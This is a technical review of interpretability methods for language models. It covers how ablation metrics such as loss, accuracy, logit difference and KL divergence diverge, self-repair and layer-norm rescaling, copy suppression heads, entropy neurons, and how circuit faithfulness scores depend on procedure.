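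Xu uses the OLMo result to argue that heads can be important before their attention pattern has formed, since at that point they barely attended to the first token. This conclusion depends on using accuracy, because loss did not show that the heads were important at that point. Accuracy is probably the better measure here if overconfidence distorts loss on these passages, but the experiment should be repeated with more than one measure and more than five random sets.

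Removing heads can also change the logits substantially while barely changing accuracy. In the companion paper, Xu removed five heads from OLMoE on the indirect object task. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points from a baseline of 58.6%, while the logit difference between the two names fell from 3.95 to 0.95. In OLMo, on the task of completing a range with a later year, removing five heads lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points but reduced the gap between the average logits of later and earlier years by 1.98. Xu concludes from these cases that accuracy is the wrong primary measure for such studies.

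Both of those logit measures compare tokens with one another, so the cases support using a logit difference but give no particular support to the raw target logit. A similar measure is possible on ordinary text, even though nobody has chosen a wrong answer in advance. At each position, one could take the incorrect token that the intact model ranked highest and record how far the correct token's logit moved relative to that token's. Reporting this alongside loss and accuracy would show whether a fall in the target logit also changed how the correct token compared with that alternative. Reporting the log-normaliser as well would take no extra computation, since the program already computes it for the loss.

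### Effectiveness and helpfulness of single weights

A large effect on a logit may also not show up in the loss, even when the model has no later layers to compensate. One example is the one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, where Turner and colleagues could measure the influence of individual connections far more precisely than anyone could in a billion-parameter model.

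Turner and colleagues studied connections called virtual weights. Each is the direct effect of one interpretable part of the model on another, such as the effect of the input token "IN" on the logit of "E", and is calculated by multiplying the matrices along a path through the residual stream. Single neurons in the MLP tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers also trained a transcoder, a substitute network that imitates the MLP using 4,096 more interpretable features. Writing out every connection turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

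The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model processes in pieces. After "IN", the correct next token is "E", and the model predicts it by adding up three contributions. The direct contribution from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". Only "E" scores fairly well on all three, so checking just the top token for each component would miss it.

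The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit goes to "utions". Turner and colleagues judge such weights by effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness approximates the KL divergence that removing a weight would cause, and helpfulness is the average rise in loss from removing it.

For a weight that acts directly on one logit, the change in loss has an exact formula. Suppose the weight adds $c$ to the logit of token $j$, which has probability $p_j$ in the intact model, and the actual next token is $y$. Removing the weight changes the loss by

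$$\Delta L = \log\left(1 - p_j\left(1 - e^{-c}\right)\right) + c\,\mathbf{1}[\,j = y\,]$$

If $c$ is positive, the first term is always negative, because removing the weight moves probability from token $j$ to the others. The second term applies only when $j$ is the correct token. Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, the second term never applies to that weight, and the weight's only effect there is a very small harm.

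The formula also shows why the two scores can disagree. Suppose a weight adds 2 to a token's logit in some context, and the intact model gives that token a probability of 10%. Removing the weight lowers the probability to 1.5%. If the token actually follows about 4.5% of the time, the removal leaves the average loss unchanged. If the true frequency is 20%, the removal raises the average loss by 0.31 nats, and if it is 2%, the removal lowers the loss by 0.05 nats, even though effectiveness is the same in both cases.

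Harmful weights were common across the model but weak. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect, and the remaining weights, about 40%, had a negative average. Many of these averages were too close to zero for their signs to be reliable. The total benefit from the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from the harmful ones.

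Sorting by effectiveness usually brought useful connections to the top. For "IN", it moved "utions" far down the list and put "T" and "E" first and second, both sensible continuations in capitals. It worked less well for an MLP feature that responded mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages. That feature's largest weights pointed to pieces of Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved these down but left other harmful weights among the helpful ones. Raw size was sometimes a good guide too. For example, a Chinese-text feature's large weights to pieces of Chinese characters were quite helpful.

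### Removing the least effective weights

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order of increasing effectiveness and measured the loss on held-out text. The perplexities below follow from the intact model's loss of 3.38 nats.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss | Perplexity | Virtual weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.4 | 331 million |
| 45% | 0.0001 | 29.4 | 182 million |
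| 70% | 0.011 | 29.7 | 99 million |
| 85% | 0.070 | 31.5 | 50 million |

Removing weights by raw size instead did far more damage at every level. This supports using effectiveness to find weights that a model can do without. Although effectiveness can't reliably separate helpful weights from harmful ones, a weight with almost no effect on the output can't help or harm much.

Removing 85% of the virtual weights does little damage, which may make the model sound simpler than it is. The 50 million weights that remain are still about 17 times the original model's parameter count. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the original parameter count, performance suffered badly. They estimate from their sample that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the weights, but keeping 99% would take 13.6%. These estimates treat each weight's effect as separate,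 but removing many weights together can do more or less damage than the sum of their individual effects.

Unlike the parts that engineers remove to compress a model, a virtual weight has no single parameter to delete, because it is a product of matrices that many other virtual weights share. Removing 70% of the virtual weights therefore leaves the original transformer the same size.

The small model makes the results precise but limits how far they apply. It has one layer, four attention heads and no layer norm, so the formula gives the exact effect of a weight that acts on a logit. In Pythia, removing an early head changes the input to every later layer and the scale that the layer norm applies. The small model was trained on only about 98 million tokens, so it may have had more harmful weights than a fully trained model. The transcoder is an imperfect copy of the MLP, and Turner and colleagues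 added its error back to the output without scoring that error. They also say that neither score scales well to the largest models. Helpfulness took too much computation to calculate for every weight, even in this small model.

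## Components that oppose, compensate for or rescale the answer

In a transformer with many layers, the damage from ablating a component can be much smaller than the component's own contribution to the answer, because later components change their outputs in response and the final layer norm rescales what remains. Sometimes the model scores better without the component.

### Direct and total effects

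McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use causal inference to make the distinction between direct and total effects precise. When a researcher replaces a component's output $h$ with $\tilde h$, the total effect on the logit of token $y$ is

$$\text{TE} = z_y^{\text{ablated}} - z_y^{\text{intact}}$$

For the direct effect, the researcher makes the same replacement but holds every other component at its output from the intact run. Only one term in the residual stream changes, so

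$$\text{DE} = \frac{u_y\cdot(\tilde h - h)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the number by which the final layer norm divided the stream in the intact run. Both effects are negative if the component was helping.

An early layer can have a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because its output affects the answer mainly through later components. But McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. They had expected it to be at least as large in general, since an ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt whatever depends on it.

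Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the gap between the two effects self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{TE} - \text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Ablating a component can have a total effect of zero in two quite different networks. In a toy model from McGrath and colleagues, one component adds $x$ to the output and a later component adds $f$. In the first network, $f$ is always $-x$, so the later component cancels the earlier one's contribution. In the second, $f$ is zero as long as the earlier component works, and the later component adds the missing $x$ when it doesn't. Removing the earlier component leaves the output unchanged in both networks, even though it produced the whole output in the second and never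 influenced it in the first.

Direct effects from different papers are not always comparable, because papers differ in what they hold fixed when measuring them. Wang and colleagues freeze the other attention heads but let the MLPs and layer norms respond. McGrath and colleagues freeze everything, including the divisor $\sigma$. For neurons in the last layer, the divisor is the only thing left to freeze.

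### Heads that lower the correct answer

Wang and colleagues looked for the heads in GPT-2 small that write the answer to the indirect object task. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits only along paths that bypass other heads. The logit difference dropped sharply for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name mover heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it into the prediction. It rose for heads 10.7 and 11.10, called negative heads, which also attend to the correct name but lower its logit.

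Wang and colleagues then checked whether the heads do this for names in general. They calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name, and counted how often that name was among the top five tokens. The rate was above 95% for the three name movers and below 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the output, the rate was 98% for the negative heads and 12% for an average head, so the negative heads perform nearly the same copying operation but lower the name's logit instead of raising it.

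Oddly, training produces some heads that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge, which would limit the loss when a confident prediction is wrong. They couldn't test this with their sentences, because the name the heads suppress is always the correct one.

### Why the same head helps on ordinary text

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studied GPT-2's head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a dataset that resembles the model's training data. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", because words that have appeared once often recur. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

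McDougall and colleagues looked at the 5% of predictions where removing the head raised the loss most, which accounted for half of the head's benefit. In 80% of a sample of these predictions, the model was about to repeat a word from the context, the head attended to that word, and the word was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most. The head's weights show the same pattern. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes the head suppress it more than nearly any other.

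| | Indirect object sentences | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| What head 10.7 suppresses | The correct name | A word that the model is about to repeat, right or wrong |
| Effect of removing the head | The logit difference rises | The average loss rises slightly |
| Apparent role | Harmful | Helpful on average |

Logit difference and loss seem to disagree about this head more because they were measured on different texts than because they are different metrics. Suppose the head lowers a token's logit by 1, to a probability of 20%. Removing the head raises the probability to 40%. If the token does come next, the loss falls by 0.70 nats, and if anything else comes next, it rises by 0.30. Removing the head therefore raises the average loss whenever the token follows less than about 30% of the time. In the indirect object sentences, the suppressed name follows every time, so removing the head should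 lower the loss as well as raise the logit difference. On text where the repeated word is often wrong, the head would improve the logit difference between the actual next word and the repeated one.

The head's average benefit is small. McDougall and colleagues show the loss only on a chart whose axis runs from 3.03 to 3.044 nats, so ablating the head raises it by at most 0.014 nats, or about 0.3 points of perplexity. (A footnote puts the head's direct effect on the loss above 0.05 nats, which doesn't fit on that axis.) The effects on individual predictions are much larger, but they largely cancel in the average because the head makes nearly as many predictions worse as it makes better. Most heads in the last three layers also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions.

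Head 10.7 also makes the model less confident. Most heads lower the entropy of the output, which measures how widely the probability is spread, but 10.7 raises it more than any other head. It also reduces overconfidence on McDougall and colleagues' calibration measure, although they write in one sentence that removing the head makes the model underconfident, the reverse of what their measurements imply. These results fit the hedging idea, but the researchers do not treat them as proof of why the head formed, since the reduced overconfidence could be a side effect of suppressing naive copying.

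### How much of the head's effect copy suppression explains

To test the explanation, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From that output, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token the head was attending to. They compared the result with removing the head's direct effect altogether:

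$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

where $D$ is the average distance from the intact model. The answer depends heavily on how one measures that distance.

| Distance from the intact model | Share explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average absolute change in loss | 45% |

The 82% benefits from cancellation, because errors of opposite sign on different tokens offset each other in a signed average.

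Much of the gap between 76.9% and 45% may arise because KL divergence depends on the square of small logit changes and the change in loss doesn't. If the explanation misses 48% of every logit change, the unexplained KL divergence is 0.48², or 23%, which gives a score of 77%. The absolute change in loss gives a score of only 52%. KL divergence also gives more weight to the tokens on which the head has its largest effects, and copy suppression describes those best. In the top 1% of predictions by KL divergence, copy suppression explains 88.1%.

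McDougall and colleagues point out another difference between loss and KL divergence. If the correct token has a probability of 0.1% and an ablation lowers its logit by 1, the loss rises by about 1 nat, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0004. Their procedure keeps only tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability, so it discards cases like this, and discarding them barely raises the KL divergence.

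There are other reasons to treat the 76.9% figure cautiously. The same procedure recovers more than half of the KL divergence for many other heads, although head 10.7 scores highest. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated where the head attends using only the strength of the model's prediction for each earlier word. This recovered 25% of the KL divergence, or 61% after they included related words and fitted two adjustment factors for every token in the vocabulary. Copy suppression clearly seems to be the head's main function, but what triggers it is less well understood.

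Similar heads appear in GPT-2 medium, with weaker examples in Pythia models. Across models, the heads that suppress the correct name also tend to suppress the correct continuation of repeated random tokens. Heads that seem to oppose the correct answer on only one task are therefore probably instances of a more general mechanism.

### Heads that take over after a removal

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 from its usual 3.56, because other heads took over. They had expected the model to fail at the task. They selected eight of these other heads and called them backup name movers. Four attended and copied much like the originals, while the rest behaved in more varied ways. The negative heads also opposed the correct name less, and head 10.7 began to favour it.

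The change in the negative heads follows from copy suppression. Once the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have no such prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers, and divided its change by the total change over all later components. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. When the negative heads received the name movers' output from sentences with unrelated names, they attended almost equally to both names, so their suppression seems to depend on the name movers.

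The backup heads can always copy names, but the name movers' output makes them attend less to a name that has already been copied. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it. Most backup heads must respond to something in the name movers' output other than the residual stream direction that raises the logit of "Mary", because deleting that direction from the output made little difference to them. McDougall and colleagues had first suspected that the backup heads respond to that direction.

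The two negative heads also compensate for each other. Head 11.10 has less to suppress when 10.7 has already suppressed a word, and it suppresses more when 10.7 is ablated. This path through 11.10 accounts for up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the loss. Oddly, blocking the path hardly changed the KL divergence, so an effect can evidently matter for the loss but barely change the KL divergence, even within one experiment.

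### Compensation across layers and texts

McGrath and colleagues tested for compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, then recorded the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token, minus the mean logit. To find where any compensation came from, they also measured every later layer's direct effect before and after the replacement.

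"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" describes an example in which attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after attention layer 18 was ablated. The paper calls this the Hydra effect. Later MLP layers lower the logit of the leading token in the intact model, and they lowered it less when the ablated attention layer was no longer raising it. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that contributed 2 logits would therefore appear to contribute only 0.6 in an ordinary ablation.

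Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout causes backup behaviour. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so the model might learn to compensate for missing parts. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on general text, rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They ablated each head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens from the Pile, the model's training data. Since most heads do little on most tokens, they examined the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. They found many heads whose removal lowered the correct token's logit by less than their direct effect, and saw the same pattern in GPT-2 and Llama models.

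Compensation varied greatly from token to token. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how far the logit would fall. On some tokens, the model overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose. A statement such as "the model repairs 70% of the damage" can be true on average for certain layers and prompts, but it can't be used to correct the result for one head on one sentence.

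A few MLP neurons provide part of the compensation. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit, and a neuron responds to the head by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, the most active such neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases that Rushing and Nanda examined. The neurons that compensate differ between texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens, so a researcher has no fixed set of backup neurons to remove along with the head.

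Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that models may compensate because each layer improves on a draft of the prediction held in the residual stream. If one head fails to move a name, the draft still lacks it, and a later head can supply it. They note that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text when the usual name movers are intact, so they don't serve only as replacements. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, don't seem to have backups, which counts against the idea, though Rushing and Nanda describe that evidence as anecdotal.

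### What the final layer norm restores

Compensation appears even in the last layer of Pythia models, where no attention or MLP layer follows. The only thing left to respond is the final layer norm. It divides the stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. If removing a head makes the stream shorter, the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution to the logits grows. Rushing and Nanda derive the total change for a head in the last layer:

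$$\Delta z_y = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z_y + \frac{S}{S'}\,\text{DE}$$

The first term is the growth of the existing logit. The second is the head's direct effect, slightly enlarged.

On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, the divisor shrank in 90.7% of cases under resample ablation, 98.8% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer shortened the stream by about 5%. Suppose such a head adds 0.5 to a correct token whose logit is 10, and nothing to a rival token whose logit is 8. For the loss below, suppose also that these are the only two plausible tokens.

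| | Intact | Head removed, divisor held fixed | Head removed, divisor recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token's logit | 10 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Rival's logit | 8 | 8 | 8.42 |
| Logit difference | 2 | 1.5 | 1.58 |
| Loss | 0.127 | 0.201 | 0.187 |

The target logit shows a complete recovery, but the logit difference shows recovery of only 16% of the damage, because the smaller divisor also raises the rival's logit. Rushing and Nanda subtract the mean logit, but this doesn't remove a rise that only the leading tokens share. If the head had added only 0.3, the correct token's logit would have ended at 10.2, higher than before the removal. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases under zero ablation.

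They estimate that, across models and layers, the layer norm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they call this figure directional rather than precise. They measured it on the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects and clipped each token's share to between 0% and 100%, because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. An average of 30% could mean that the layer norm offset 30% of the effect on every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If the model restores 60% of a direct effect in total, for example, then 30% of the direct effect is half of the self-repair.

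The estimate uses the target logit, so the share would probably be smaller if measured by the logit difference between the target and a close competing token. The rescaling changes the model's confidence but does not replace the information that the head carried.

### Why small damage doesn't show that a component was idle

An engineer who wants to delete a head needs to know the total effect, because the deployed model will include the compensation. If the loss doesn't rise on a broad sample of text, the engineer doesn't need to know whether the head was idle or another head compensated for its removal.

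A small change after ablation doesn't show that a head does little in the intact model. In the indirect object task, the three name movers write most of the answer, yet removing all three reduces the logit difference by only 5%. Ranking heads by total effect would put them below heads that contribute much less but have no substitute. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components may be more robust to ablation.

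A component's large direct effect on a logit doesn't show that it changes the model's final output, because later components may erase that effect in the intact model. Researchers can distinguish erasure from compensation by comparing the later components' direct effects before and after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did. A later component that stops lowering the logit was erasing the ablated component's effect, while one that starts raising it is compensating for the ablation. In GPT-2 small, both happen at once.

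Researchers can also remove suspected substitutes together with the original, but they need to know which they are, and removing more heads takes the model further from its normal state. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about compensation when the aim is only to sort components into important and unimportant. A few components usually matter far more than the others, so even a large proportional error leaves them near the top. Borderline components could still be misclassified.

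### Neurons that act through the layer norm

Some neurons function mainly through rescaling by the layer norm, which Rushing and Nanda treat as a side effect of ablation. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a few neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small that have large output weights but barely affect any token's logit relative to the others. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, so these neurons are presumably useful.

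Their outputs point in directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the last dozen or so contribute nearly nothing to any logit. Writing $w$ for a neuron's output direction and $n$ for its activation, adding $n\,w$ to the stream leaves every product $u_v \cdot x$ almost unchanged. However, it makes the stream longer, so the layer norm's divisor grows from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ and all the logits shrink:

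$$z_v' \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\, z_v$$

This spreads the probability more evenly over the vocabulary. Stolfo and colleagues call these neurons "entropy neurons", following earlier work that noticed their effect on entropy but did not explain it.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and an entropy neuron that multiplies all the logits by 0.8. Removing the neuron restores the logits to their full size.

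| | With the neuron | Neuron removed |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of "Mary", "John", "the" and a fourth word | 2.4, 0, −0.8, −1.6 | 3, 0, −1, −2 |
| Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Entropy, in nats | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Loss if "Mary" comes next | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Loss if "the" comes next | 3.34 | 4.07 |
| Top-ranked token | "Mary" | "Mary" |

The KL divergence between the two columns is 0.024. The neuron acts only through the divisor, so its direct effect on every logit is zero when the divisor is held fixed. Accuracy doesn't change either, since multiplying all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order. Logit difference does change, but in a study of name prediction this neuron would look like one that opposes "Mary". The neuron raises the loss by 0.07 nats when "Mary" comes next and lowers it by 0.73 when "the" does, so it lowers the average loss if "the"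 comes next more than about 8% of the time and "Mary" otherwise.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by fixing each neuron at its average activation over 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the average absolute change in loss twice, once with the layer norm's divisor free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. It made a substantial difference for six entropy neurons, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because no attention or MLP layer follows these neurons. However, an absolute change in loss doesn't show whether a neuron helps or harms.

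Researchers capped the activation of one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small at its average and measured how the loss changed on individual tokens. The cap slightly lowered the loss when the model was right, but often raised it substantially when the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model strongly but wrongly expected "Mes" to continue as "otherapy", and the neuron's uncapped activation reduced the loss from this mistake.

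The neuron becomes especially active on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues immediately repeated 100-token passages and capped the neuron's activation at its average over the first copy. During the second copy, the entropy fell by up to 70%. The neuron's activation depends on induction heads. When they forced three of these heads to attend only to the first token of the text, the activation dropped almost to its level before the repetition.

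When a sequence repeats exactly, the model's copying is nearly always right, so hedging should raise the loss. A researcher who tested the neuron only on such sequences could wrongly conclude that it was harmful, and could make the same mistake about head 10.7 by testing it only on indirect object sentences. Hedging helps on ordinary text, where an apparent repetition sometimes continues differently.

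Stolfo and colleagues found neurons of this kind in models from several families, including Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In LLaMA2 7B, removing them changed the entropy considerably but rarely changed the top-ranked token. They caution that effects vary between models and that entropy is only a proxy for confidence.

Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the layer norm during an ablation so that its rescaling doesn't affect the result. This is sensible for a head that copies names, but it would hide almost all of an entropy neuron's effect, which comes from that rescaling. Stolfo and colleagues ran the ablation both with and without freezing, which avoids having to choose in advance.

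### Neurons that follow word frequency

Some neurons change confidence by acting on the logits themselves. When a model has little idea what comes next, a reasonable fallback is to predict each token about as often as it occurs in general. Stolfo and colleagues found that the less confident Pythia 410M is, the closer its output lies to these overall frequencies. They then looked for neurons that move the output towards or away from them. If $f_v$ is the frequency of token $v$, such a neuron changes the logits by roughly

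$$a_v = \beta\left(\log f_v - \overline{\log f}\right)$$

where the bar denotes the average over the vocabulary and $\beta$ depends on how active the neuron is.

To test this, they removed a neuron and restored only the part of the logits that lies along the frequency pattern. For five selected neurons, this greatly reduced the effect on the loss. They call the remaining effect "direct", using the word in yet another sense, since the change along the frequency pattern is itself a direct change to the logits.

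One of these neurons brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies and makes the model less confident. It does this by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones, the opposite of what we would expect. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. As with the entropy neuron, removing this neuron lowers the loss on tokens that the model already predicts correctly.

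Logit difference can miss these neurons in a way that it doesn't miss entropy neurons. Removing a frequency neuron changes the difference between a correct token $y$ and a rival $w$ by

$$\Delta\text{LD} = -\beta \log\frac{f_y}{f_w}$$

If "Mary" and "John" are equally common, a neuron that acts on token frequency doesn't change their logit difference, however active it is. If the rival is instead "the" and occurs 100 times as often as "Mary", a neuron with $\beta = -0.1$ adds 0.46 to the logit difference, and removing the neuron lowers the difference by the same amount. An entropy neuron changes the gap between any two tokens whose logits differ, whatever their frequencies. Researchers often choose rival words that are as similar as possible to the correct one. This makes the logit difference easier to interpret, but it also makes neurons that act on frequency harder to detect. Loss and KL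 divergence include the common words that this comparison leaves out.

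## How circuits and sparse autoencoders are scored as percentages

Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads account for most of GPT-2 small's performance on the indirect object task. To support this, they kept each head only at the word positions where it plays a part, which came to 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. They mean-ablated the other combinations and left the MLPs intact. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

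A high percentage doesn't show that a circuit contains everything the model uses. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one. Either would score 100% alone. To catch such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, and compared the average logit differences $F$:

$$\text{incompleteness} = \left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

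The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, such as the name movers, but it reached 3.09 for the worst sets found by searching, nearly as large as the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the 0.46 of the full circuit, but it was easier to prove incomplete.

Dividing by 3.56 also assumes that a circuit with nothing in it would score zero. Many later studies measure that baseline instead:

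$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the chosen measure and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the replacement activations come from sentences in which "John" is the right answer, so the fully ablated model has a logit difference of −3.56. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.10 would then score 6.66/7.12, or 94%, with the same shortfall of 0.46 from the full model.

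### How far the procedure moves the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much such scores depend on the procedure. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
- which replacement values to use
- whether to ablate at every word position
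- whether to destroy the original signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

The main case was the indirect object circuit. Ablating a component changes what all later components receive from it, while ablating a connection changes what only one of them receives.

| Change in procedure | Effect on the circuit's score |
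|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of components | Substantially higher |
| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, though significantly so only for components |
| Ablate at every position, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Compute the mean activation from more sentences | Higher |
| Test sentences that mention the correct name second | Higher than for those that mention it first |

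When Miller and colleagues ablated connections and took the circuit's word positions into account, the median score was well over 100%. This test best matches the claim made by Wang and colleagues, who described their circuit in terms of connections and positions. Miller and colleagues suggest that such a score would have made Wang and colleagues less confident and might have led them to a different circuit.

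Two other circuits were similarly sensitive. The circuit that completes Python documentation scored much better when connections were ablated with mean activations than with resampled ones. The other circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it scored about 33%, the same as random guessing. Under resample ablation, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%, because every replacement activation came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. The original study of this circuit was meant only to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this result doesn't refute it.

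Miller and colleagues argue that some of this sensitivity is unavoidable because the replacement value helps to define the task. They show this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x", and one connection in the transformer carries only the position of each character. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so the circuit must include that connection. Resample ablation preserves it, because positions are the same in every input, so the circuit can omit the connection. Three search algorithms that used resample ablation, or an approximation to it, had failed to match the circuit defined by zero ablation, but they perfectly matched the one defined by resample ablation.

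### Averaging before or after dividing

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then divided. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed a percentage for each sentence and averaged those. In the notation of this section, the two scores are

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i(C)}{\sum_i m_i(M)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{m_i(C)}{m_i(M)}$$

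Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4, 4 and 0.1 on three sentences, and the circuit has 3, 3 and 1. The circuit's total is 86% of the full model's. The percentages for each sentence are 75%, 75% and 1,000%, which average 383%. The third sentence dominates the average because its percentage is calculated by dividing by the full model's logit difference, which is close to zero.

Miller and colleagues found individual sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes such extreme scores to small denominators rather than to a serious defect in the circuit. It favours the ratio of totals for judging search algorithms, which also add up scores over all samples when they choose connections.

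Errors can cancel in the ratio of totals. If the model's logit difference is 4 on two sentences and the circuit's is 6 on one and 2 on the other, the ratio is 100%, although the circuit is off by half each time. Averaging the absolute error $|1 - m_i(C)/m_i(M)|$ would give 50%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that an aggregate score can hide failures on individual inputs. Small denominators probably don't explain all the variation in the indirect object circuit, since even the middle half of its scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Reporting the ratio of totals together with the spread in logits would avoid both small denominators and hidden errors.

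### Searching with KL divergence or a task score

The choice of measure has a further effect when an algorithm uses it to build the circuit. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which works backwards from the model's output and tries removing each connection in turn. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current circuit and $H'$ the circuit without the connection, ACDC deletes the connection when

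$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

A larger threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. For the task of completing a range of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC with the measures earlier researchers had used for each task, such as logit difference for the indirect object task and probability difference for the task with years. They compared the resulting circuits with the published ones. In the table, a score of 1 means a perfect match, and a random ranking of connections would score roughly 0.5.

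| Task | KL divergence | Task-specific measure | KL divergence, with zeros as replacement values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Later years | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |

Overshoot, where a circuit's logit difference exceeds the model's, helps explain the poor results for logit difference. While an early version of ACDC ran on the indirect object task, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the model. Suppose the algorithm is set to match the model's logit difference, and a head adds 0.8 to the circuit's. If the circuit is at 4.5, deleting the head brings it closer to 3.55, so the algorithm deletes it. If the circuit is at 3.5, deleting the same head moves it further away, so the algorithm keeps it. The result then depends on the order in which the algorithm tests the connections.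 KL divergence penalizes circuits that overshoot as well as those that fall short.

Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the least flawed measure they tried, but warn that results vary too much between tasks to support a general rule. Its advantage also depends on the algorithm. When they adapted the importance score that Michel and colleagues had used for pruning, the task-specific measures did slightly better than KL divergence on all three tasks, scoring 0.836 against 0.789 on the indirect object task. That method ranks all components before pruning, so it may be less prone to overshoot.

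ACDC never recovered negative heads when it optimised logit difference, and even with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the published circuits are also an imperfect standard, because people assembled them by hand and may have missed connections.

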